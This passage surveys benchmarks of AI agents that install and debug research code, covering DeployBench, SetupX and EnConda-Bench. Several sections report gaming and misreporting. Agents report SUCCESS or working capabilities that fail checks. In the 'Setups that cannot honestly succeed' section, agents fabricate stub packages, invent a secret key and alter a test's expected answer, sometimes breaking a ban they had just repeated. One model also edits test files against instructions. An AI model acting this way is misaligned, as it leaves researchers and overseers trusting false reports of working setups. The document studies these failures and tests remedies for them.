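- C4 runs the program on several GPUs, each with its own copy of the model and a different part of the data. The GPUs have to exchange results through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library.
- C5 compares the agent's report on the environment with what the other checks found.

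Some repositories cannot run on a CPU and others do not support multiple GPUs, so C1 to C4 have different denominators. The four agents used models from late 2025, and newer models may well score higher.

| Check | GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex | GLM-4.7 in Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 in NexAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0: missing imports out of 2,858 | 675 (23.6%) | 761 (26.6%) | 728 (25.5%) | 722 (25.3%) |
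| C1: runs on a CPU | 17/29 (58.6%) | 16/29 (55.2%) | 15/29 (51.7%) | 16/29 (55.2%) |
| C2: framework can access the GPU | 35/44 (79.5%) | 40/44 (90.9%) | 41/44 (93.2%) | 41/44 (93.2%) |
| C3: runs on one GPU | 19/43 (44.2%) | 21/43 (48.8%) | 18/43 (41.9%) | 21/43 (48.8%) |
| C4: runs on several GPUs | 11/32 (34.4%) | 12/32 (37.5%) | 12/32 (37.5%) | 11/32 (34.4%) |
| C5: false claims in reports | 4 | 18 | 20 | 16 |

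The agents differ by only a few repositories on most checks, so the table is weak evidence of which is best. The drop from C2 to C3 is much larger than these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the GPU accessible (C2) in 41 repositories but passed the single-GPU check (C3) in 18. C3 does not apply to one repository, so in at least 22 repositories the GPU was accessible but the code failed to run on it. For GPT-5.1-Codex, this happened in at least 15.

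Much of the drop from C2 to C3 probably comes from software that the repository needs on any hardware, rather than from GPU computation. C2 tests the framework, while C3 requires the repository's own code to run. Repository code also failed in 41% to 48% of the cases where it should have run on a CPU. That check covers a different and smaller set of repositories, so one cannot simply subtract the rates.

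The modules missing in failed runs support this reading. Some were compiled GPU extensions such as FlashAttention, but others were ordinary training loggers such as wandb and tensorboard, which a person could install with a single command. Some repositories also needed a second framework besides PyTorch, such as JAX or TensorFlow.

The further drop from one GPU to several is less certain, because eleven repositories count for C3 but not for C4. Sonnet 4.5 passed C3 in 18 repositories and C4 in 12. If six of its C3 successes were among those eleven, it passed C3 and C4 equally often in the 32 repositories that support several GPUs, so there was no overall loss between the two stages. This is possible given the totals. For the DeepSeek agent, the same explanation would require ten successes among the eleven, which is less plausible, so its results suggest that at least some repositories fail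 only at the multi-GPU stage.

Processing more tokens did not obviously help either. The DeepSeek agent processed about 957,000 tokens per repository, 20 times as many as GPT-5.1-Codex, but both passed C4 in 11 of 32 cases. The models and scaffolds also differ, so this comparison cannot show what either agent would have gained from a larger budget.

### How mmcv can import and still not work

A partly installed package can mislead an agent. For example, the repository for Sapiens, a family of computer-vision models from Meta, depends on mmcv, a library that contains both Python files and compiled operators (fast routines for particular calculations on images). The operators have to match the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA.

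GPT-5.1-Codex and the DeepSeek agent each built an environment in which PyTorch could access the GPU. Both environments also included mmcv, but its compiled file, mmcv.\_ext, was missing. The training program imports mmcv.ops, which loads that file, so the program stopped with an error before training began. This error prevented the CPU run and both GPU runs. A plain "import mmcv" can still succeed without the compiled file because it needs only the Python files.

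Installing more packages did not give either agent the right build of mmcv. GPT-5.1-Codex spent 12.4 minutes and built an 11.67 GB environment, almost twice its average size. The DeepSeek agent spent 10.3 minutes and built one of 11.59 GB. To get the right build, an agent has to find a wheel made for the installed PyTorch and CUDA versions, or compile mmcv itself with a suitable compiler.

A check for missing imports would probably have overlooked the fault, because mmcv.ops exists as Python code. Running "import mmcv.ops" would have revealed it in seconds. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that agents should test the imports that the real program runs, not just check that the main packages are present.

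### False claims and blank fields

At the end of each session, the agent fills in a structured report stating where Python is installed, which versions of the main libraries are installed, and whether capabilities such as multi-GPU training work. C5 counts a claim as false if the location does not exist, the version differs from the installed one, or a capability reported as working fails its check. Across the four agents, 55 of the 58 false claims were about capabilities. For example, one agent reported that nano-vllm, a small program for running language models, was ready for inference, although FlashAttention was missing and the first run failed.

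Wang and colleagues suspect that agents conclude from installation logs that the setup is ready, without running the program. The results fit this explanation, since an agent can learn from a log which version of PyTorch is installed but not whether the repository's own code runs.

GPT-5.1-Codex made only four false claims, against 16 to 20 for the others, but it did not build noticeably better environments. The difference is largely because it often wrote "null" when it was uncertain, and C5 counts only positive claims that turn out to be false. An agent that wrote "null" in every field would get a perfect score on C5 even if nothing in the environment worked.

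One could instead divide the number of false claims by the number of claims the agent made. Four errors in ten claims would then be worse than 16 in a hundred. (These totals are invented, because the published results give only the number of errors.) Still, it is partly reasonable to reward blank fields. A researcher who reads "null" knows that a test is still needed, while one who reads "ok" may start an expensive run and lose a day. The count of false claims is a useful measure of this risk, but it should be reported with the success rates. Wang and colleagues plan to ask for evidence with every "ok", such as a record of the commands the agent ran.

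### Learning from earlier failures

The same conflicts recur in many repositories, so an agent might do better if it remembered how it solved them. SetupX stores each lesson as a record with four parts: the signs of the problem, advice in plain language, commands that may fix it, and a count of how often the advice has worked. The advice in one record, for lock file conflicts like the one in fhempy, is not to bypass the lock file with pip. SetupX retrieved this record 63 times. A language model reviewed the later steps and counted 37 successes and 15 failures. The other 11 cases were unclear.

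SetupX also saves a snapshot of the container before it tries a stored fix. This is useful because a failed installation may have replaced other packages, which uninstalling the new package does not restore. If a problem appears several steps later, the agent can go back to any earlier snapshot.

Zhou and colleagues tested SetupX on the 100 EnvBench repositories, after removing any stored lessons it had learned from them. Every system used Qwen3.5-Plus, and the pair of investigating and verifying agents decided whether each setup passed. SetupX passed on 92 repositories with its remaining lessons and on 82 with none. Claude Code passed on 73, and ExecutionAgent, the best of the specialised tools, passed on 59.

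SetupX passed on 92 repositories with memory and 82 without it, and the lower score was still nine points above Claude Code's. The gain of ten repositories is encouraging, but it comes from a single round of runs and is not a precise estimate. It also depends on retrieving the right lesson. When Zhou and colleagues added irrelevant records and removed the step in which a language model selects the best matches, SetupX passed on 81 repositories, one fewer than without any memory. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 did not change the score of 92.

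SetupX may not achieve the same gain on ResearchEnvBench, for two reasons. First, its own verifier runs the tests during setup and separates setup faults from bugs in the project, much as the final judges do. This is good practice, but it may give SetupX an advantage under this scoring method. Second, its remaining failures were mainly in AI and machine-learning projects and in infrastructure software, and the test did not require programs to run on several GPUs.

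### Several agents or more attempts

EnvAgent divides the work among several agents. One scans the repository, another inspects the hardware, a third makes a plan, and others write the Dockerfile and summarise what went wrong after each attempt. Ordinary programs handle routine steps such as running Docker and collecting logs. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 54 repositories, of which 21 were research artifacts and the rest established open-source projects. (They named this benchmark EnvBench as well, but it has no connection with the one from JetBrains.)

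The baselines were Codex with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. With the same four models, EnvAgent produced an average of 43.5 environments that could be built and started, against 23.5 for the baselines. Its lead ranged from 8 environments with GPT-4.1 mini to 27 with GPT-4.1. EnvAgent did best with Claude Opus 4, producing 49 environments. These met about 82% of the weighted requirements that the researchers had written for each repository, so here too a container could start without meeting every requirement.

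The models were already old when the results appeared, and Cheng and colleagues chose cheaper ones so that a strong model would not hide the effect of the scaffold. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from having several agents. The baselines spent an average of 23 to 84 seconds per repository, and EnvAgent 12 to 43 minutes. With Claude Opus 4, the average cost rose from $0.58 to $10.50 per repository. The baseline prompt asked for a Dockerfile that would work when built, but didn't tell the agent to build and repair it. A single agent told to keep building, reading errors and trying again might have achieved much of the same gain.

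The older results from JetBrains make this explanation more likely, though JetBrains did not test EnvAgent. On the Java and Kotlin repositories, GPT-4o succeeded in 8.6% of cases when it had to write the setup script in one go, and in 29.5% when it worked as a single agent that could run commands and react to the output. On the Python repositories, the same change raised the share of scripts that finished without an error from 47% to 94%, but the share that left no missing imports rose only from 5.5% to 6.7%.

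## Judging whether an environment is finished

An agent that sets up a research repository has to decide when to stop. It cannot see the benchmark's verifier, so it has to choose its own test of success. If that test is too weak, the agent stops while something is still missing. This may explain many of the false claims agents make in ResearchEnvBench.

Importing a package takes a second, but the import can succeed even when compiled parts are missing. A demo on invented data may run the paper's central algorithm but skip the code that loads real data and evaluates the model. A short run of one of the paper's experiments uses nearly everything a researcher will need, but it takes much more effort because the agent has to pick an experiment, download the model and data, and shorten the run to a few minutes.

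### Fifty-one papers on empty machines

DeployBench, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests both this decision and the installation. (ResearchEnvBench's first author is a different Wang.) Its 51 tasks come from research published between 2008 and 2025: 25 from machine learning, 19 from computer systems and seven from scientific computing. Twenty-two tasks need a GPU. Five require the agent to compile a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and start it inside a simulated computer. Ten use code that dates from 2011 to 2018 and that nobody has updated since 2020.

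The agent starts on a fresh virtual machine without GPU drivers or Docker and has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. At the end it must write a runbook, a file that gives the setup status as SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED and lists the commands for repeating its test.

A hidden verifier then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments, such as a single epoch of training, in the environment the agent left behind. A general check first searches the log for common failures, including missing packages, compilation errors, crashes and running out of memory. If it finds none, a task-specific check looks for the expected outputs or other evidence that the experiment ran. The researchers wrote a reference setup script for each task, and all 51 scripts pass.

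Five models each attempted every task once in the OpenHands scaffold. The table separates attempts that the agent ended from those that reached the time or step limit.

| Model | Tasks solved | Passed when the agent chose to stop | Passed when a limit ended the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 of 51 (51.0%) | 19 of 31 | 7 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 51 (47.1%) | 20 of 25 | 4 of 26 |
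| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 of 51 (27.5%) | 13 of 28 | 1 of 23 |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 of 51 (11.8%) | 4 of 32 | 2 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 of 51 (7.8%) | 3 of 45 | 1 of 6 |

The top two models differ by only two tasks, which could easily be chance. Newer models would probably score higher, and the ranking may also depend on the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in several scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands (57% vs. 49%) but lost to it in a simpler scaffold called PI (30% vs. 60%).

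Old code was harder to set up. Across the five models, 20% of attempts at the legacy tasks succeeded, compared with 31% of attempts at the others. Five of the ten legacy tasks required changes to make the code work with modern compilers and libraries, as did three of the 41 newer tasks. Attempts at the kernel tasks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 41% for the other systems tasks.

All five models failed on nineteen tasks. One of these, the GPU version of a task based on the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, involved the wrong version of the Theano framework, a missing CUDA compiler and an outdated copy of another library. An AI agent with access to the machines diagnosed each failure, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the unsolved tasks combine more kinds of fault, with an average of 3.5 compared with 2.6 for tasks that some models solved. But they counted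 a fault if it appeared in any failed attempt, and the unsolved tasks had five failed attempts each while the others averaged fewer than three. Part of the difference therefore comes from counting faults over more attempts.

### How the 181 failed attempts ended

The general check caught 82 of the 181 failures. The other 99 (54.7%) passed it but failed the task-specific check. With the general check alone, the five models' average score would have been 68% instead of 29%. A lack of error messages is therefore poor evidence that research code works.

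Of the failed attempts, 52 ran out of time, 27 reached the maximum number of steps and 102 ended because the agent chose to stop. The runbooks suggest that the agent misjudged completion in only some of these 102 attempts, though Wang and colleagues treat all of them as evidence of this problem. In 60 cases the agent wrongly reported SUCCESS. In another 32 it reported PARTIAL, which Wang and colleagues also count as a mismatch with the verifier. But an agent that reports PARTIAL on an incomplete environment has judged it correctly, and may have been unable to go further.

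Agents mistakenly reported SUCCESS in 60 attempts, a third of all failures. These include every failure in which one of the three best models chose to stop. SUCCESS reports were correct at most about half the time. Agents chose to stop in 59 of the attempts that passed, and one of those had a PARTIAL report, so at most 58 SUCCESS reports were correct, compared with the 60 that were false.

Reports of trouble were much more reliable. Only one of the 33 environments with a PARTIAL report passed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, has a similar result. The record of the agent's work contradicted nine final reports of completion, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

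In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent ran a real script, program or training command from the repository before it stopped, but this usually tested the wrong thing or was a weaker test than the verifier's. In the other 16 cases, all from Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini, the agent only imported packages, displayed a help page, ran a toy example or wrote its runbook.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In fifteen attempts, seven of them by GPT-5.3-Codex, the environment passed but the agent reached a limit while still working on it or before finishing its report. A stricter test would reduce false reports of success, but it would also take time, and even a few minutes matter in a ten-minute budget.

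### AdaLoRA and SILT

AdaLoRA adapts a large language model with little compute by training small extra matrices, and it decides during training how large each one should be. GPT-5.3-Codex installed PyTorch with GPU support and loralib, the paper's own package. It then wrote a test that used the package in a toy model. After the test passed, it reported SUCCESS and stopped.

The verifier instead tried to run the repository's script run_glue.py, which trains a language model called DeBERTa on standard language tests. The run was set to use 64 training examples and three training steps, enough for AdaLoRA to write the file recording its chosen sizes. The script could not start because huggingface_hub, a package for downloading models and data, was missing. The toy test had not revealed this because it ran only the new algorithm and none of the software around it.

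SILT, a storage system from 2011, was harder. It uses an old version of TBB, a library for running tasks in parallel, and relies on types that newer versions no longer contain. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed some file paths and replaced the simpler types, but the program still did not compile. The model reported PARTIAL and stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility layer that provides the old types using modern C++ features, changed eight other files, and passed.

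DeployBench gives the same zero to GPT-5.4-Mini's attempt at SILT and GPT-5.3-Codex's attempt at AdaLoRA, but the two are quite different for a researcher. She can see from the PARTIAL report that work remains, whereas she may lose an afternoon before she finds out that the SUCCESS report is false.

### Could the agents have known the target?

DeployBench's prompt instructs agents to run "a simple smoke test", a quick check that the basics work. The suggested options are a small demo or a short run with minimal data, and the paper's full experiments are forbidden. An agent that ran a small demo and stopped would arguably have followed the instructions. A paper may also contain several experiments that need different software, and agents aren't told which one the verifier will run.

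However, the prompt also says that the user will run experiments later, and it tells the agent to read the paper to work out a minimal test. It requires the agent to download any models and data the test needs, and to use the GPU if there is one. An agent could infer from this that the environment has to support the paper's experiments. In the AdaLoRA case, the agent did not need to guess the exact dataset, because any attempt to start the script would have exposed the missing package.

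The reference scripts show that a correct setup passes, but the people who wrote them knew what the verifier would run, so the scripts don't show whether an agent could infer this from the request. A better test would be to give some agents the name of the experiment and compare their scores with those of agents that had to infer it. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 99 task-specific failures come from poor judgement and how many from an ambiguous request.

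Results from a benchmark with clearer targets suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had nine newer models build and modify software in steps of two to four hours. Wherever possible, they derived the instructions and hidden tests from the same source, such as a programming language's official specification, and they often gave agents sample tests. Agents still stopped early. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and in 52% the agent reported that the step was complete without mentioning any failing test or missing feature.

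An agent's unreserved report that a step was complete was weak evidence that the step was correct. Of the steps agents reported this way, 57% failed hidden tests, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since 26% of the steps it reported as complete without reservations failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. These tasks involve writing software, so the percentages do not transfer directly to installation, but an agent setting up an environment must also decide when to stop.

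Zeng and colleagues also report that failing agents often relied on tests they had written themselves, which repeated any misreading of the specification. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful agent built an independent test program and fixed the bugs it found. For a research repository, the paper's own script can serve as an independent check because the agent did not write it.

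Telling an agent to check again may achieve little if it repeats the same check. Li and colleagues studied a scaffold that prompts the agent to go over every requirement before it finishes. Of the 45 failures they examined of the model Kimi K3 in this scaffold, 35 ended with a final report, and in every report the agent claimed to have verified all requirements. In one task, the agent had to build a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, got a perfect match and took this as proof. When prompted to check again, it repeated the same comparison, even though the picture had 123 wrong pixels.

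### What agents do after a command fails

A failed command is one of the few clear signs that an environment is not ready. Wang and colleagues classified how agents responded to 2,809 failed commands. Agents read a log or file, or changed the command before retrying, 52.9% of the time in successful attempts and 36.3% of the time in failed attempts. They kept waiting or repeated much the same thing 41.0% of the time in successful attempts and 56.9% of the time in failed attempts.

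This is a correlation, and an easier task may produce clearer error messages, which make it easier both to respond sensibly and to succeed. Gemini-3.1-Pro also dominates the data. It accounts for 1,748 of the failed commands, and at least 1,285 of these must belong to failed attempts, because successful attempts by all five models contain only 463. Many were slow commands that OpenHands stopped waiting for and counted as failed, although they may still have been running. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided most of these failures by setting its own time limit on every command, whereas Gemini set one on 2% of its commands. Part of the difference between successful and failed attempts may therefore be a difference between Gemini and the other models.

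More convincing evidence comes from ten pairs of attempts examined by Li and colleagues, in which the same model tried the same task in two scaffolds. In attempts that passed, agents responded to signs of failure with diagnosis or repair 81% of the time, compared with 56% in attempts that failed. The sample is small, and the scaffolds differed in the information they gave the model. In a separate case, Kimi K3 started an image program that waited forever for input. The PI scaffold sets no time limit by default, so the agent received no sign of the failure before the task ended. Another scaffold stopped the same kind of command after five minutes, and the agent then found the cause and passed.

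### Setups that cannot honestly succeed

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the environment cannot be finished, for example because a package exists only on a company's private server. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, tests what agents do in this situation, using small repositories built for the purpose.

Each repository contains tests that need a package the agent cannot legitimately obtain. For example, one package is on a password-protected server, and another is available only from a vendor. A passing test counts as fabrication, because the agent can pass only by changing the test or inventing a replacement for the package, such as a stub (a module with the right function names but without the real functionality).

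Matter first tried two existing setup tools, Repo2Run and SetupX, with several models. Almost every agent fabricated the package, and the tools mostly reported success. Repo2Run considers an environment ready if Python can find and load the tests, even if they fail. SetupX also accepted fabricated packages, although it has agents for investigation and verification.

These agents sometimes restored what was missing instead of fabricating it. Matter removed a publicly available component from each of three real repositories, and SetupX restored it correctly each time. In a fourth, the tests needed a secret key that was not available anywhere. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then made one up and changed the test's expected answer to match.

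A rule against fabrication helped only somewhat. Matter added two sentences to SetupX's prompt, forbidding replacement packages and telling the agent to report that the setup was impossible. With Qwen3.5-Plus, fabrication fell from 16 of 16 attempts to 15 of 24. In a later experiment with the same rule in the prompt, fabrication occurred in all 12 attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Putting the rule in the repository's instructions for contributors made little difference, partly because many agents never opened the file. Fabrication occurred in 21 of 24 attempts with the rule there and 24 of 24 without it.

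Some agents broke a rule they had just repeated. One wrote that it was not allowed to create a stub, tried the private server without success, and then created the package anyway, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". The logs show that the agent had read the rule, but what it wrote before acting may not be why it acted.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

Matter then built a simpler agent, MinimalSetupAgent, to test remedies one at a time. Asking the agent to report whether the tests pass, instead of asking it to make them pass, had no effect. It fabricated the package in all 24 attempts with each wording. The other remedies, mainly from earlier research on coding agents that cheat on tests, included a tool for reporting problems, a general policy against cheating, and an explicit ban on replacement packages. The table shows in how many of 16 attempts the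 agent fabricated the package.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy with explicit ban | 14 | 3 |
| Policy with explicit ban, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit ban in the prompt, with an instruction to stop | 3 | 0 |
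| The same prompt with the reporting tool, which ends the attempt | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool alone had no effect because neither model used it. With Qwen, the explicit ban also did little unless the agent had the tool or a direct instruction in its prompt. Avoiding fabrication did not necessarily make an attempt good. With the ban in the prompt but no reporting tool, the 13 Qwen attempts without fabrication ran until the 60-step limit. When the agent had the tool and using it ended the attempt, 15 of 16 attempts ended with a report that the setup was impossible.

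A useful remedy must also not stop agents from completing setups that are possible. Matter included one repository that agents could set up honestly, and they did so in every graded attempt without reporting a false problem. This is reassuring, though a single repository with clear instructions is an easy test.

The most effective remedy did not transfer directly to the existing tools. Repo2Run extracts commands from the model's text, and when Matter added reporting as one more text command, the agent still fabricated in all 16 attempts. In SetupX, it fabricated in seven. Matter then changed both tools to use native tool calls, a separate format that model providers offer for actions. Fabrication fell to zero in SetupX but only to 13 out of 16 in Repo2Run, which reminded the agent after every step to get the tests to pass. Replacing Repo2Run's prompt and removing the reminder eliminated fabrication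 there too, but Matter made both changes together, so it is unclear which one was responsible.

These rates come from two models and two impossible repositories in the main comparison, and they do not estimate how often agents fabricate packages in ordinary work. The repositories were also artificial, and at least one agent remarked on this. Developers often use stubs to run tests when a service is unavailable, so an agent could reasonably regard one as acceptable if nothing forbids it. Attempts that broke an explicit ban are harder to excuse. Matter's scoring depends only on whether the tests pass, so an agent that created a stub would count as cheating even if it clearly told the user.

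DeployBench cannot show how often this happens with real papers, because it excludes papers whose data or model weights were unavailable. Its verifier would probably catch many stubs, since it checks for an experiment's outputs, which a stub that only passes a few tests is unlikely to produce.

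## Debugging with and without an error message

Faults in research code differ in how clearly they point to their cause. A direct crash stops the program with a message that identifies the cause, such as the missing package in DeployBench's AdaLoRA task. A delayed crash happens later in the program than the mistake that caused it. For example, a program might drop a column from a table on line 12 and fail when it tries to plot that column on line 60. The traceback then leads to line 60 instead of line 12, where the mistake is. With a silent fault, the program runs to the end and reports a wrong result.

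*torchtest2* (2026), which introduces a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, gives some idea of how common silent faults are. Of 28 reported PyTorch problems from an earlier collection, 13 raised an exception, nine were silent and six were questions rather than bugs, so nine of the 22 real bugs were silent. The true share may well be higher, because a fault enters such a collection only after somebody notices it.

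### A learning rate that falls too fast

Suppose a researcher wants to train an image classifier for 90 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold every 30 epochs. Training programs divide the data into batches, which are small groups of examples, and update the model after each batch. Here an epoch has 100 batches. The schedule keeps a counter n and sets

learning rate = 0.1 × 10^(−⌊n/30⌋)

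where ⌊n/30⌋ is n/30 rounded down. The program should increase n by one after every epoch, but somebody has put that command inside the loop over batches. The learning rate is now 0.01 after 30 batches, 0.001 after 60 and 0.0001 after 90, all within the first epoch. By the end of the second epoch it is 0.0000001. Nothing crashes, because a tiny learning rate is a valid setting, and the program saves a model after 90 epochs as usual.

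The sum of the learning rates over all updates roughly measures how far the model can move during training. The correct schedule gives 3,000 × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001) = 333, and the faulty one gives 30 × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) ≈ 3.3. By this measure, the faulty schedule allows about 1% of the intended movement, nine-tenths of it in the first 30 batches.

The quickest way to find the fault is to print the learning rate at the end of the first epoch, when it should be 0.1 but is 0.0001. The loss, which measures the model's error on the training data, is a weaker clue. It falls for the first few dozen batches and then stays almost flat, but mislabelled data or a model that is too small could produce a similar curve, especially if the program prints the loss only once per epoch. The researcher can hold the learning rate at 0.1 and train for a few epochs to tell these causes apart. If the loss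 keeps falling, the schedule is probably at fault. She can also compare the models saved after epochs 2 and 20, whose weights will be practically identical.

Some sensible tests would miss the fault. If she tests the program on a single batch of data, each epoch has only one batch, so the faulty schedule behaves exactly like the correct one. SUPER's tasks with ten training examples could hide the fault for the same reason, and DeployBench's AdaLoRA test runs only three training steps, too few to reach the first cut.

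With other silent faults, even the loss looks normal. *TTrace* (2025) gives an example from distributed training, in which several processors share the work. The faulty program's loss stayed close to a correct program's for many steps, so a researcher watching the curve would have had little reason to stop the run.

### Planting or collecting faults

A benchmark can plant faults in working code or collect them from a project's history. Researchers know exactly where a planted fault is and how to undo it, but it may not resemble the mistakes people make. Collected faults are real, but the fix is usually public, so a model may have seen it in training. The bug report can also reveal the fix. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark of faults in robot software, cites a finding that about a third of the SWE-bench problems solved by SWE-agent with GPT-4 had descriptions that leaked the solution.

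Earlier studies cited in *RoboDx* found that a hint about where the fault lies also raises repair rates. A benchmark that scores only the repair may therefore credit an agent with a diagnosis that somebody else made. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) avoids this by scoring only the diagnosis. Its 120 real incidents come from 11 distributed systems outside machine learning. The agent gets an incident report, evidence such as logs, and the pre-fix code, and has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure.

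*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSDBench, a benchmark of short data-analysis programs that includes delayed crashes, where the program fails at a later line than the one that caused the crash. The researchers had GPT-4o plant errors in working code and also collected programs that a weaker model had written incorrectly. They traced each run to record the line that caused the crash and the line where it happened, which differ in 356 of the 741 programs with a single error. The model being tested has to name both lines and predict the error message without running the code.

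DeepSeek-V3 did best on the programs with one error, identifying the line that caused the crash in 48.3% of cases and the line where the program crashed in 34.5%. The second figure matters less for agents, because an agent can run the program and read that line in the traceback. When a program had several errors, no model in the main comparison found the causes more than 21.4% of the time. These models date from 2024, and newer ones with access to a computer would probably do much better.

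### Errors planted in installation instructions

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, planted errors in READMEs. Their benchmark, EnConda-Bench, uses 323 repositories whose installation instructions people had checked. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a line or two to produce 1,772 faulty READMEs with two errors each. One, for example, lists Python 3.6 as supported when the project needs 3.8 or later. Others contain a wrong command or file path, or list the steps in the wrong order.

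To check that the errors mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write a setup script from each faulty README, then ran the script. If the setup worked anyway, they rejected the error. They chose a weak model because a stronger one might have corrected the mistake without comment. After a second check by the model and by people, 1,230 READMEs remained. The researchers then split and combined the errors to make 4,201 tasks with 9,471 errors in total. EnConda-Bench excludes silent faults because every error has to make the setup fail.

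The agent receives the repository, the faulty README and a basic container, and has to write a working setup script. Kuang and colleagues divide the work into planning, perception (finding the error), feedback (working out a fix) and action. They score perception by the error types and descriptions the agent gives, and feedback by the fixes it suggests. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether the descriptions and fixes match the known answers. To measure planning and action together, they run the script and the project's tests. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

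| Scaffold | F1 for error types | Correct descriptions | Correct fixes | Working environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer, no tools) | 50.8% | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| Installamatic | 53.8% | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| SWE-agent | 58.2% | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenHands | 60.1% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 60.6% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 built fewer working environments than Claude in all four scaffolds. *EvoConfig* (2026) reused all 4,201 tasks but ran them with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so its results cannot show how newer models would do.

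The F1 scores for error types are less impressive than they look, because an agent could score up to 55% by listing all six of the benchmark's types for every README. It would have perfect recall and a precision of at most 9,471 / (6 × 4,201), or 38%. GPT-4.1 without a scaffold came close to this strategy, with a recall of 90.6% and a precision of 33.4%. The descriptions are better evidence of a diagnosis, since agents sometimes named the right type without finding the faulty command.

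Scoring diagnosis and repair separately is more useful for comparing OpenHands with Repo2Run. Their diagnoses were about equally accurate, but Repo2Run's fixes were correct much more often, and it built twice as many working environments. Repo2Run restores the last stable state when a command fails, which may have helped. Wang and colleagues also found that successful attempts in DeployBench included a sensible response to a failed command more often than unsuccessful ones did.

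Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn a correct diagnosis into a working setup. The drop from 47.3% correct fixes to 22.9% working environments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a README contains 2.25 errors on average and the agent usually has to fix them all. An agent that fixed each error independently with a probability of 47.3% would fix 2.25 errors about 18% of the time. The same calculation for OpenHands gives 10%, close to the observed 10.6%. Many READMEs have only one error, which raises the expected rate, so agents probably failed to carry some correct fixes into the script. The researchers saw this in individual cases, and in others the agent introduced new faults.

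### Debugging tasks in ML-Dev-Bench

*ML-Dev-Bench* (Padigela, Shah and Juyal, 2025) tested agents on 30 machine-learning tasks, including seven debugging tasks, with the common packages already installed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved four of the debugging tasks with either OpenHands or a simple ReAct scaffold. The other three agents, which used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, each solved one or two.

Four of the five agents fixed a mismatch in array shapes that affected the model's calculations, and three fixed a similar mismatch in a training program. Three fixed a loss that had become NaN ("not a number", often because numbers grew too large). A NaN loss doesn't always stop the program, but it is visible in the log. Both agents that used Claude corrected the normalisation for a pretrained model.

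No agent solved the remaining three tasks, which involved a model and its data loader, the evaluation of a small language model called TinyBERT, and a vision model. On the data loader task, OpenHands with Claude processed about 785,000 tokens, 18 times as many as on the first shape mismatch. The pattern fits SUPER's finding that agents do better with an explicit error message, but seven tasks are not enough to separate the effect of the message from that of the amount of code involved. Gemini often edited the test files despite instructions not to, so a debugging benchmark also has to protect its tests from edits.

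### SilentTrain Bench

Research on silent faults has mostly produced tools for detecting them. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes one such tool, TrainCheck, which infers rules that a correct training run should obey and checks for violations. Benchmarks that test whether agents can repair silent faults are rare and small.

One of them is SilentTrain Bench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026). (This is a different Li from the one who compared scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4.) The researchers, most of them at Meta, had the company's model Muse Spark 1.1 write the benchmark in ten rounds of ten tasks each. The model drew on TrainCheck's collection of silent errors and on bug fixes in projects such as PyTorch and nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Every fault lets training finish but worsens the metric.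 The agent has to write a patch that restores performance. It has up to 24 hours per task but only four CPU cores.

The early versions were too easy, and Muse Spark still scored above 92 out of 100 after five rounds. In one draft, the training program lacked the command that clears the gradients (the numbers that determine each update), so gradients from old batches kept adding up. In another task, the program discarded incomplete batches and had too little data to fill one, so it trained on nothing. An AI reviewer objected that these mistakes are well known and that the models had probably memorised the answers, which are online.

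The researchers then continued the benchmark both with and without human guidance. The guidance for Muse Spark was to use jobs lasting several hours, include complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade patches by testing the program's behaviour. The table gives the scores on the hardest accepted version from each.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
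| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 83.8 | 48.8 |

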